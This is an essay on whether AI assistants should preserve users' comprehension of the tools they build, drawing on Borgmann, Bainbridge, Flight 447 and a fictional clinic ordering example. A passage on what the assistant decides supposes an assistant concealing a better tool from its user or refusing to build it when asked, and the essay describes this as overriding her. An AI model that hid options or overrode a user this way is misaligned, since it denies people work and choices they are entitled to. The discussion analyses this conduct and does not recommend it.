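# Whether aligned AI should preserve human comprehension of the tools people use

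## What understanding a tool means, and where AI assistants come in

AI assistants build, choose, explain or operate tools on a person's behalf, such as by writing software, setting up spreadsheets, or picking or running a forecasting method. Often an assistant could produce more than one working tool for the same job, and the one that performs best may be one its user cannot understand. Philosophers of technology, safety engineers, AI developers and software designers disagree about whether a well-behaved assistant should then protect the user's understanding, even if the tool performs somewhat worse as a result. They disagree partly about values and partly about facts. The factual questions are whether opaque tools work better, whether understanding helps the people who have it, whether reliance on AI weakens it, and what people would have to give up to keep it.

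In this fictional example, a small clinic spends 10,000 pounds a month on supplies such as gloves, dressings and test kits. Its manager asks an AI assistant for a tool to work out the weekly order. The assistant could write a sheet of six rules: count the stock every Monday; reorder anything with less than two weeks' use left; order enough for six weeks; never order more than the shelf holds; order 50% more of winter items from October to February; and halve the order for anything that expires within three months. With the sheet, the clinic wastes 8% of its budget, or 800 pounds a month, on expired stock and rush deliveries. The assistant could instead train a model on the clinic's past orders and appointments. With the model, the clinic wastes 5%, or 500 pounds a month, but nobody there can follow how it calculates the orders. The model saves 3,600 pounds a year compared with the sheet,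 an amount a small practice would notice but could afford to lose.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) surveys "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and leave much of the programming to an AI system. The term originally meant doing this without understanding the code, but it now covers both professionals who check the result and people who cannot program. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator, built in under fifteen minutes, that counts the weeks since a patient's last eye injection. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a teacher of children aged 6 to 11 has an assistant build an app for managing school trips.

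### Four things people mean by understanding

Understanding a tool means knowing enough about how it produces its results to predict, question, adjust or repair it. This understanding comes in degrees and includes several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one kind without another.

Operating knowledge is knowing which action gives which result, without knowing why. The clinic's receptionist can type in Monday's stock count and get an order list equally well with the sheet or the model.

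A working model is a simplified but usable picture of how a tool's parts produce its results. A manager who has read the six rules can predict on Friday roughly what Monday's order will be, and can object if the list contains something the rules would not produce, without knowing the formulas in the cells. With the learned model, she may know that it uses appointments and past orders, but that is not enough to predict the order.

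Knowledge of limits is knowing when a tool is likely to fail and when to trust it. Both ordering tools suit ordinary months, but a vaccination campaign would disrupt either one. A person can know a tool's limits without having a working model of it. A manager who compares the learned model's orders with actual use for a year might discover that it over-orders after public holidays but not know why. But such a comparison reveals only failures that have already happened, while someone who knows the rules can sometimes foresee a failure. A working model doesn't guarantee knowledge of limits either, since someone could recite all six rules and never notice that they assume weekly deliveries.

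The ability to repair a tool becomes apparent when circumstances change. If the supplier starts delivering every four weeks, the manager can raise the sheet's two-week threshold to five, but the learned model needs retraining by somebody who knows how. Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that, because programs must change as demands change, the main aim of programming is for programmers to build this kind of knowledge, a theory of how the program solves its problem. In a passage reproduced in *Theory of a program*, he calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved. A dead program may still run and give useful results, and people notice it is dead only when someone asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently.

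By that standard, the learned model is dead at the clinic from its first day, and so is the six-rule sheet if nobody reads it. A tool is readable if its user *can* follow its workings with reasonable effort, but people often do not make the effort. Naur was also writing about teams of human programmers. An AI assistant that can reread and rewrite a program in minutes may keep it alive in practice even if no person holds its theory. A large part of the remaining dispute is about whether that is good enough.

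### What the user understands and what somebody understands

Nobody at the clinic understands how its vaccine refrigerator works, but nobody worries about this because a technician does. A tool is opaque if its *user* cannot follow how it works, whether or not anyone else can. This definition leaves open whether the user's own understanding is the kind that matters.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that software development never required any one person to understand a whole system, only enough shared understanding across the team for safe change, coordination and accountability. The worry about AI-written code is that a developer may accept it without building that understanding, leaving the whole team without it. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) want to preserve the understanding that future maintenance will require and spread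 it beyond one person, but they do not aim to understand every generated line. There is little direct evidence of how much understanding is lost, since empirical studies of missing comprehension of particular pieces of software are still rare, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

It matters in practice to the clinic whether the person who understands the tool is the manager, a contractor who answers the phone, or an engineer at a distant company who could work it out if anyone asked. People seem to be poor at keeping track of who understands something. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave volunteers brief descriptions of made-up natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock, without explaining how they worked. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the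 figures. In the first experiment, 69 participants rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale. Those who read that scientists understood the phenomenon gave an average rating of 2.42, compared with 1.79 for those who read that scientists did not. A second experiment added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep the explanation secret, and the effect was smaller. The average rating was 1.77 when the explanation was secret, 1.93 when it was open, and 1.63 when scientists had none.

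These differences are small and at the bottom of the scale, and they concern helium rain rather than an ordering tool. But people show the same overconfidence about familiar objects. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, Sloman told Cook that people on average rate their understanding of zippers, toilets and ballpoint pens at the middle of a seven-point scale, which overstates what they know. A manager's report that she understands her ordering tool is therefore weak evidence that she does. Asking her to predict next Monday's order would be a better test.

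### Why a tool can be opaque

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Concealment means keeping a tool's workings secret, as when a company sells the clinic an ordering model without disclosing how it works. A contract or a law could require disclosure, although the company might then refuse to sell.

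Technical illiteracy is a limitation of the user. Suppose the assistant writes the six rules as a short computer program and the manager can't read code. The rules are as simple as before, and she could learn to read them, or the assistant could easily put them into plain English. However, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* cautions that a plausible AI-generated explanation does not necessarily produce lasting understanding.

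The third kind comes from the method itself. Burrell attributed it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and the scale at which people reason. The clinic's learned model might combine thousands of numbers, none of which stands for anything like "winter". Publishing them would not help the manager, and a statistics course would not help her much. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) extends the point to experts, who may be able to understand a system in principle but not in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for a person to examine. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the learning process can be as hard to follow as the model it produces, so an engineer may be unable to tell why the clinic's records led to this particular model.

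Of the three sources, only complexity in the method forces a trade-off between performance and comprehension. When the obstacle is unfamiliar code, an assistant can usually remove it without changing the tool's output. Much of the apparent conflict between the two goals may come from obstacles that can be removed this way.

### The assistant and the tools it makes

Large language models, the systems behind today's assistants, are themselves opaque in Burrell's third sense, and researchers in a dedicated field try to interpret them. Whether people should understand the tools that assistants make or replace is a separate question, because an opaque assistant may still produce a tool that anyone can understand.

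Inventory research has real examples similar to the clinic's. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, trained a language model to write stock-ordering rules as code. During training, the model earned a reward only when a rule passed a check for being executable and interpretable and also cost less than the best of a set of standard readable rules. Savings could not make up for failing the check. The resulting rules had win rates of 83% on synthetic data and 67% on real data against five readable baselines. Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models*, had a language model propose the form of a rule and a separate solver set its numbers, then fed the simulated results back for another round. After ten rounds, the rules cut costs by an average of 30.0% compared with the standard "order up to a fixed level" rule, which is known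 to be weak when deliveries take time and unmet demand is lost. The best rules used recognisable devices such as order caps and reorder thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) credits a short rule found by its AlphaEvolve system with recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and says that one advantage of having the rule as human-readable code is that it is easier to interpret and debug.

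In this work, "interpretable" means interpretable to a specialist. For Huang and colleagues, it can mean that a rule uses bounded arithmetic or a threshold structure that an auditor could check, but a clinic manager might still find such a rule hard to follow.

The assistant and the tool also aren't always separate. If the manager tells the assistant to keep the clinic stocked and it places the orders itself, the assistant may be the only ordering tool left to understand.

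### What the assistant decides

In a job like the clinic's, the assistant settles several things that the user may never notice:

- Which tool it builds. If the manager asks only for "something to handle our orders", either the sheet or the model would answer the request.
- What it offers by default. It can present both tools, or present one and mention the other if asked. A manager who does not know that a readable version exists will not ask for it.
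- What it explains unasked. It might hand over the order list alone, or add a line on why gloves are up this week and a warning that the tool has never seen a vaccination campaign.
- Whether it ever holds back the better tool. The assistant could build the 8% sheet although it knows how to reach 5%.

An assistant can hold back in different ways. If it recommends the sheet and explains its drawbacks, it is giving ordinary advice. If it never mentions the model, it conceals something the manager would want to know, and if it refuses to build the model when she asks for it, it overrides her. AI developers' published rules for their assistants apply mostly to the last two cases.

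The choice of tool also affects which safeguards people can use later. Ong and colleagues sort clinician-made software into three tiers by risk. For administrative tools that a team shares, they want a second person to review the logic and a named person to be responsible for maintenance. A supply-ordering tool probably belongs in that tier. A colleague can review six rules quickly. With the learned model, she can check whether past orders came out well, but she has no written logic to review.

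### Deskilling and overreliance

Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) includes both cases and distinguishes two reasons they might matter. The skill may be needed when the tool fails, or exercising it may be valuable in itself. Some medical writers use narrower definitions. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) reserve "deskilling" for decline through disuse, call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling", and use "mis-skilling" for acquiring a flawed competence that looks like real learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the three terms to Berzin and Topol, and stresses that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career.

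Readable tools can also erode their users' skills. A manager who once judged orders by eye may lose that skill after two years of using the six-rule sheet, even while fully understanding the sheet. Skill at a task differs from comprehension of the tool that does it, and an assistant might preserve one without the other.

Overreliance is following a tool's output when it is wrong and the user could have known. For example, the manager overrelies on the model by approving an order for 400 boxes of gloves when the cupboard holds 60. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, and also counts delegating to a system when one should not. The broader definition matters for opaque tools because, if nobody at the clinic could detect the model's errors, approving them is not overreliance in the narrow sense. A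 tool could then score well simply because users cannot detect its mistakes. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the aim as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, which is close to knowledge of limits. A manager who approves every order from a very accurate model will do well on average without having that ability.

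### Five views

Albert Borgmann criticized technology that delivers results while hiding the machinery behind them. Philosophers who follow him hold that understanding one's tools is part of a good life, so the clinic may lose something by using the model even if the model always orders well. Safety engineers more often value understanding as a safeguard, because someone must notice when the orders go wrong and be able to manage without the tool or its supplier. Others reply that people need not understand what serves them well, and that the clinic should judge the model by its record, as it judges its refrigerator. Those who put the user's authority first want the assistant to explain both tools, including their drawbacks, and let the manager decide. A fifth view, which draws on human-computer interaction research, is that tools should show their workings where it matters. The model might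 flag an unusual order and give its main reasons, but leave routine orders unexplained.

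## The view that understanding one's tools is part of a good life

The philosopher Albert Borgmann made the fullest case for this view in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). He argued that a life spent among things that call for skill and attention is better than one spent receiving results, even when the tools never fail and the results are just as good.

### The hearth and central heating

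Borgmann's best-known example is heating a house. As *Devices of Engagement* (Verbeek, 2002) summarises the argument, a household with a hearth had to chop wood, fill and clean the fireplace, and sit around it together. Central heating requires them only to turn a thermostat.

The warmth of a hearth came with work and company. Central heating separates the warmth, which Borgmann called the commodity, from the machinery that produces it. The machinery can then change completely while the commodity stays the same. A family that replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump may notice no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* gives the example of a watch, which tells the time whether a spring or a microchip drives it. Since users want only the commodity, makers improve a device by making the commodity quicker, safer, easier and more widely available. They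 also hide the machinery, because it would get in the way if it demanded attention, and users no longer need to understand it. Borgmann called this pattern the device paradigm.

Borgmann thought that older labor-saving tools kept a rough balance between the demands of making and using them. A blacksmith needed strength and skill to make an axe, and a woodsman needed them to swing it. Most people could also once follow how food got from the field to the table, whereas someone who buys a burger at a drive-through now doesn't need to know where it came from.

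The hearth provided more than heat because people had to work to keep it going. Family members learned skills by tending it, and it gave their day a structure and brought them together in one place. Borgmann took the terms "focal things" and "focal practices" from *focus*, the Latin word for hearth. His other examples of focal practices include running, playing music, and cooking a meal and eating it with others. He believed that such activities form a person's character, since somebody who cooks for friends every week has to be patient and dependable.

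Borgmann used the case of a jogger to answer the objection that people value these activities for how they feel, which a good enough device could reproduce. The jogger loves running in the mountains near her home and is offered a job elsewhere. Her new employer offers her a simulator that reproduces her favourite paths, the smell of the pines and the fresh air on her face. Borgmann held that she would still lose something even if every sensation matched. She can start and stop the simulated run at will, so it commits her to nothing, whereas a real run means driving to the trail and putting up with the weather. Anyone who judges a life only by how it feels from the inside will reject this, and will then have little reason to accept the rest of the view. If only results and feelings count, the user loses nothing when a tool produces both by hidden means.

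Borgmann thought focal practices need protection even though owning a thermostat stops nobody from lighting a fire. He argued that the easier option is usually reasonable on any given evening, but that many such evenings can add up to a life the person regrets. Judging devices one at a time therefore misses their cumulative effect. He proposed modest remedies, namely regular family dinners, a television in the basement, and public money for ball fields and jazz festivals. He admitted that they might look like "pretty weak tea" beside climate change and inequality.

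He also did not oppose devices in general. He distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as preparing a meal for one's family. On his account, technology mostly removed bad burdens from about 1850 to 1950 and has since turned increasingly to convenience, as in the move from clean water to flavoured water in plastic bottles. He wanted to cut back the device paradigm but accepted that skis and bicycles support an engaging activity without doing it for the user.

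### Knowledge, control and competence

Three other writers reach conclusions that resemble Borgmann's, but they defend different things.

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) that the strongest cause of alienation in the modern world is people's failure to understand machines, not the machines themselves. Marx had argued that workers are alienated because someone else owns the machines. Simondon replied that an owner who knows only what a factory yields is as cut off from its machines as the workers who operate them. His remedy was to teach how machines work as part of general culture. He would have wanted householders to understand their boilers, not to go back to heating with a hearth.

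Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, was concerned with people's control over their tools. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called a tool convivial if anyone can use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for their own purposes. He counted the telephone as convivial because callers choose what to say and no official can dictate it. Few callers could explain how a telephone exchange works, so a tool can be convivial in Illich's sense even if most of its users don't understand it. He objected to tools that leave people no alternative, as cars do once a city has spread too far for walking.

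Matthew Crawford, who has a doctorate in political philosophy, left a think tank to repair motorcycles and wrote *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009) about the change. He borrows Borgmann's distinction between things and devices, but he defends competence. A mechanic has to accept the facts of the machine and learns whether the diagnosis was right when the engine starts or doesn't. Crawford complains about cars built without a dipstick because their owners can't even check the oil.

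The four writers would therefore judge the clinic's two ordering tools differently. Crawford would presumably favour the six-rule sheet, because the manager can adjust it herself when the supplier changes its delivery schedule. Illich would care more about whether the clinic could change or abandon the learned model without asking permission. Simondon might accept the model if the manager learned how such models work, and he would see little merit in a sheet that nobody reads. Borgmann probably wouldn't object to either tool, since nobody at the clinic builds a life around ordering gloves. Only Simondon treats understanding the machine as the main good, while the other three value it at most as part of something else.

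### GPS among Inuit hunters in Igloolik

In *Satellite Culture* (2005), the anthropologist Claudio Aporta and his doctoral supervisor, Eric Higgs, applied Borgmann's framework to hunters in Igloolik, a settlement in the Canadian Arctic. An earlier version of the study is a chapter of Aporta's thesis, *Old Routes, New Trails* (2003).

Experienced hunters in Igloolik travel without maps or compasses. They use sixteen bearings named in relation to four winds. Because winds can shift without a traveller noticing, they check their direction against snowdrifts shaped by the prevailing wind. Boys learned this by travelling with older hunters, who asked them during tea breaks where various places lay. When Aporta began his research in 1998, about forty hunters owned GPS receivers, and perhaps twenty to thirty were using them or learning how. Cheaper and more accurate models arrived from 2000, and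 soon most people in Igloolik had access to one, at least through a relative.

GPS brought large gains. Walrus hunters chase animals far out of sight of land, and they used to burn several gallons of expensive fuel correcting their course on the way home. With a receiver, they could go straight back to camp. Thick fog could force even a respected elder to stop until it lifted, but people with GPS could keep going. On one caribou hunt, a hunter had to leave a sled behind in flat, featureless country. Two days later he led the party back to roughly the right place from memory, and Aporta's receiver showed that the sled was 0.9 kilometres to the north. Without the receiver, the hunter would have travelled in widening circles until he found the sled.

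At a meeting in March 2001, the elders of Igloolik praised GPS but worried that receivers break, that younger people would rely on them and lose what earlier generations had taught, and that an inexperienced hunter following a straight line on a screen might end up on thin ice. One elder, Louis Alianakuluk, described a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard, in which the man with the GPS led the party straight towards a field of pressure ridges and the edge of the ice. Alianakuluk overtook him and used the snowdrifts to find the way instead. In another case, a boat was returning in fog, and the elder aboard agreed that the receiver showed the correct direction to Igloolik but insisted on following the coast because he expected floating ice on the direct route. George Qulaut, who was driving the boat, concluded that the receiver had given the correct direction and that the elder had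 been right about the ice.

Aporta and Higgs argued that GPS makes engagement with the land optional. Using a compass or sextant requires some knowledge of the land or sky, but using a GPS receiver does not. A traveller with GPS still keeps some connection with the surroundings, but Aporta and Higgs call it "shallow" in a passage of the published article that O'Connor quotes in *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*. They also thought that GPS solved problems the device paradigm had created. Hunters with jobs or schoolwork had to go out at weekends whatever the weather, and fast snowmobiles gave them less time to learn the country. Yet in the earlier version of the article, they warn against saying that GPS users are simply less engaged, a claim that most hunters in Igloolik would reject, and they decline to judge how much the loss matters.

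The study covers one community and relies on interviews and shared journeys. Aporta did not measure anyone's ability to find their way before and after they got a GPS receiver, and schooling, wage work and snowmobiles were changing hunters' lives over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the loss is due to GPS. Two of the elders' three worries concern safety, and someone with no interest in Borgmann would share them. The third, Alianakuluk's regret that people were giving up their "Inukness" along with the knowledge, fits Borgmann's view well.

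But the hunters stood to lose knowledge of wind, snow and ice, and learning how satellites fix a position would not bring any of it back. The Igloolik case therefore gives a reason to protect some of the practices that tools replace, though hardly any reason to make the tools themselves easier to understand.

*Current Anthropology* published the article with comments. According to a student's review, *The Meaning of Life cannot be found by Global Positioning Systems*, the geographers Palmer and Rundstrom objected that researchers in geographic information science had already worked on technology, geography and society for more than a decade, and that Aporta and Higgs had missed important distinctions. The student adds that they felt confident enough to hike in unfamiliar country because they had a GPS receiver, which increased their contact with nature, and attributes young hunters' reliance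 on GPS to a lack of programmes that teach the older methods. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Aporta's account, in which wayfinding cannot be taught as a separate subject because people learn it by watching and doing. The Igloolik Research Centre tried using GPS courses to interest young people in the older methods. The courses seem to have raised interest in both GPS and the older methods, though nobody formally evaluated them.

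### Engaging devices, nostalgia and drudgery

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that Borgmann uses "engagement" to mean both exertion, such as carrying wood, and absorption in something worth doing for its own sake, such as playing the piano. Borgmann infers that devices reduce absorption because they reduce exertion, which does not follow. People carried wood because they were cold. Central heating removed that work, and they could still do whatever they found meaningful in their evenings.

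Verbeek also gives examples of devices that create engagement. Electronic pianos are portable and take headphones, so students who move often and share thin walls can keep playing. CD players let people compare several performances of the same Bach pieces without finding a pianist. A microwave oven can even add work when a cook uses it to prepare separate portions to suit each person at the table.

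Borgmann allowed for such cases. He described the difference between things and devices as a continuum and granted that some technologies support engagement. But he would also judge a technology by what it had displaced. A CD player may serve its owner very well, for example, in a town where fewer people now play an instrument. Neither Verbeek's examples nor Borgmann's establish whether such displacement has happened.

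Verbeek's argument also leads to a stronger objection to the case for readable tools than the complaint that Borgmann was a romantic. Verbeek distinguishes involvement with an artefact itself from involvement with its surroundings and with what it provides. A pianist is involved with the piano, while someone listening intently to Bach on a CD is involved only with the music and may not know how a laser reads a disc. If the listener is fully engaged, and there seems little reason to doubt it, then engagement doesn't require understanding the tool.

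Andrew Feenberg criticises Borgmann's picture of technology as a whole. In a 2000 essay he wrote that Borgmann keeps the determinist premises of older thinkers such as Martin Heidegger, and so fails to distinguish between kinds of technology or to consider the social setting in which people use them. Feenberg's favourite example is Minitel, the terminal network that the French telephone service introduced in the early 1980s to give households access to information. Users turned it into a medium for talking to each other, which its planners had not intended. Borgmann explicitly rejected determinism and thought individuals and communities could reform their use of technology. However, he mostly proposed changes to what people do around their devices and said little about how to build better ones. Feenberg seems to be right on that point, and designers, some of them drawing on Borgmann, have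 since tried to build devices that encourage engagement.

Other critics accuse Borgmann of nostalgia. Before central heating, keeping a fire going was urgent and often exhausting work, and a campfire is pleasant today because nobody depends on it. Another student review of the Igloolik study, *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)*, applies the same objection to the Arctic. It quotes Aporta and Higgs's suggestion that Borgmann would accept GPS as a supplement to Inuit navigation but not as the main aid, and replies that such advice would amount to nagging people who face material hardship. Critics have also pointed out that many people lack the time and money for focal practices. One of them, Michael Power, thought that only the "heroic or saintly" could live as Borgmann recommends.

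The charge of nostalgia does not fit the Igloolik elders well. By Alianakuluk's own account, people there had readily taken up snowmobiles and shortwave radio, so their worries about GPS were not a general dislike of new things. Borgmann could concede nearly all of the objection about drudgery, since he never asked anyone to give up central heating and the focal practices he recommended are ones that people choose. But conceding it changes the argument, because if the boiler is what makes an open fire a pleasure, then devices that take over unwanted work help make focal practices possible, and a boiler does this equally well whether or not its owner can understand it.

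The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Borgmann thought that some ways of living are better than others whether or not the people living them agree, and someone who enjoys an evening of television may reasonably object that this is not his concern. The philosopher Robert-Jan Geerts has replied that homes, cities and devices already push people towards certain habits, so people asked to reflect on those habits are not starting from a neutral position. His reply justifies asking people to consider how they live, but not deciding for them.

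### Borgmann and generative AI

Recent essays extend the device paradigm from warmth and food to thinking. Hildebrand, in *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, argues that when ChatGPT outlines an essay or solves a problem, it turns inquiry into a commodity. The user gets the outline but misses the search that might have changed what they wanted to write. Hildebrand exempts mental chores, since hardly anyone except grade school teachers regrets the calculator. Hildebrand fears that people will lose habits of inquiry and of working things out together, but makes this prediction conditional on Borgmann being right about how new technologies displace older practices.

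*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* draws a distinction that is more useful for tool-making. People relate to a technology as an instrument when they use it with effort or skill and can explain, at least roughly, how it works. They relate to it as a device when it gives them results without effort and by means they do not understand. A third category, the companion, covers AI that stands in for a person. The same object can be an instrument to one person and a device to another. A mechanic who restores old cars knows how the parts work together, while most drivers know only that pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. The essay also mentions racing drivers, who have exceptional skill but may know nothing about the engine, so people can use a technology skilfully without understanding how it works.

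On this account, the clinic's six-rule sheet is an instrument for a manager who reads and revises it but a device for the receptionist who types in the stock count.

In *Degenerative AI*, Brake gives the example of people who want to feel like artists and can now generate striking images without touching a pencil or paint. Whether they lose anything depends on what they wanted. A generated image is enough for a shopkeeper who needs a picture for a poster, but not for someone who wanted to draw, however good it looks.

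### Which tools an assistant would protect

An assistant that followed Borgmann would protect people's comprehension of only some tools. It would take over chores but hold back where a tool threatened to replace an activity that the person values for itself. It would let the clinic's manager use the learned model unless she is one of the few people who enjoy running a stockroom.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her tell when her bread dough is ready to bake. The assistant could set up a camera and a model that sends "bake now" to her phone, or it could write her a short guide to how temperature and time affect the dough and how the dough should feel when she presses it. If she bakes two hundred loaves a night for a shop, she probably wants the camera. If she bakes on Sundays with her daughter because they both enjoy it, the guide is better, even if one loaf in ten comes out flat.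 The request is the same in both cases, so the assistant has to find out why she bakes.

The guide is better for the Sunday baker because it leaves her to judge when to bake. A readable tool would not be enough for her. The assistant could replace the camera model with a simple program whose every rule she understood, but if the program still signalled when to bake, it would take over the same judgement.

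Simondon's argument would extend protection much further, since he thought ignorance of any machine cuts a person off from part of their world. But he asked for general technical education, not mastery of each machine a person owns. Someone who tried to understand every tool an assistant made for them would have little time left for other activities, such as baking. Illich and Crawford would instead protect the tools that people depend on and might need to redirect or repair, such as the clinic's ordering tool, whether or not people enjoy using them.

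A rule that protects only what people already say they value would miss the kind of loss that worried Borgmann most. The hunters of Igloolik took up GPS for good reasons, such as fog and the price of fuel, and mainly their elders saw what might disappear. An assistant that handles one request at a time would have trouble noticing such a pattern. It could ask the Sunday baker once whether she would like to keep judging the dough herself, and then do as she says. If it kept pressing her, it could be accused of paternalism, and it would have no agreed test to justify itself, since Borgmann himself admitted that nobody can test or measure whether something is a focal thing.

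## The view that understanding is a safeguard against failure and dependence

Safety engineers value understanding for what it prevents, so their case does not depend on whether anyone enjoys the work. A clinic manager who finds stock control dull still has a reason to know how her ordering tool works if the tool might fail or its seller might double the price. People can test this case more easily than Borgmann's because failures and prices are recorded. But the case no longer holds where something else would prevent the same losses more cheaply.

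### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the best-known version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators usually have to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

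Taking over from an automated system is hard for someone who has only been watching it. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process also depends on practice. People build it by acting and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge thought they would understand and remember little of it from classroom teaching alone. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

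Watching an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm has to detect problems instead, and then somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Besides, the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who therefore has no good way to check them.

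Bainbridge concluded from this that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. This applies directly to opaque tools, and in the clinic it would mean choosing the six-rule sheet over the learned model.

Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulators if that was impractical. She knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no managers were present, which presumably kept the operators in practice.

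### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings then disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

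The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up sharply, and in under a minute the aircraft had climbed out of its safe operating range. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. The icing had made the speed displays inaccurate for about a minute at most. BEA's simulation indicated that if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with only small changes in height and pitch.

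Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The copilots had never practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Air France's aeronautical manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but BEA thought the climb probably showed that the pilots had not absorbed the theory.

The aircraft was also hard to understand. Its computers had detected that its measured speeds disagreed, but the screens showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could restart the warning.

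However, BEA also examined thirteen other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe range. Four of the crews did not identify the problem, and BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the official procedure. Most pilots kept the aircraft in its cruising attitude or descended. Steady handling seems to have protected them more than a correct diagnosis did. Flight 447 is therefore better evidence that operators need practice working without their automation than that they must understand it.

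BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require regular exercises in flying by hand near the stall, including at high altitude, and practical exercises to ensure pilots understood flight mechanics. It also asked EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to consider requiring a cockpit display of the angle at which the wings meet the air.

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. It warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. EASA published a similar bulletin that April. The FAA's alert suggested practising when the workload was low and outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. Flight 447 was cruising inside that airspace, at 35,000 feet, so pilots still need a simulator to learn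 most of what its crew lacked. In November 2013 the FAA also made training in stall recovery compulsory for US airlines, mainly because of another accident, the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor, an economist at MIT, and Manyika, a senior Google executive, apply the lesson to AI. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, which work only if the user supplies some expertise. They call the autopilot a great automation tool that gave the crew no useful help once it stopped. They contrast it with the head-up display, which projects speed, pitch and direction into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot already has control. They report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst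 tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the aircraft lands itself.

Autor and Manyika accept that some tools can work without human collaboration, as a lift does when it travels between floors. They see no problem with lost expertise if the automation never fails, or if its failure does not cause an emergency that needs an immediate response. The clinic's ordering tool probably meets the second condition, because gloves run out over days. Bainbridge herself noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. A manager who had forgotten how ordering works could spend a morning studying the stock records, whereas the crew of Flight 447 had only minutes to respond.

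### The insurance argument at the clinic

Since the clinic has time to recover, the case for understanding its ordering tool depends on how much money that understanding would save. Suppose the sheet and the learned model have the same chance, *p*, of a serious failure in any month. For example, a wholesaler might change its product codes so that the tool orders nothing for three weeks. If nobody understands the tool, the clinic notices late, cancels appointments and pays for emergency deliveries, and the failure costs 20,000 pounds (*L1*). If the manager understands it, she spots the gap early and orders by hand, and the failure costs 4,000 pounds (*L2*). Maintaining her understanding costs 50 pounds a month (*c*), about two hours of her time. The model saves 300 pounds a month (*g*) compared with the sheet.

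With the model, the clinic gains *g* but expects to lose *pL1* a month to failures. With the sheet, it pays *c* and expects to lose *pL2*. Understanding therefore pays when

*p*(*L1* − *L2*) > *g* + *c*.

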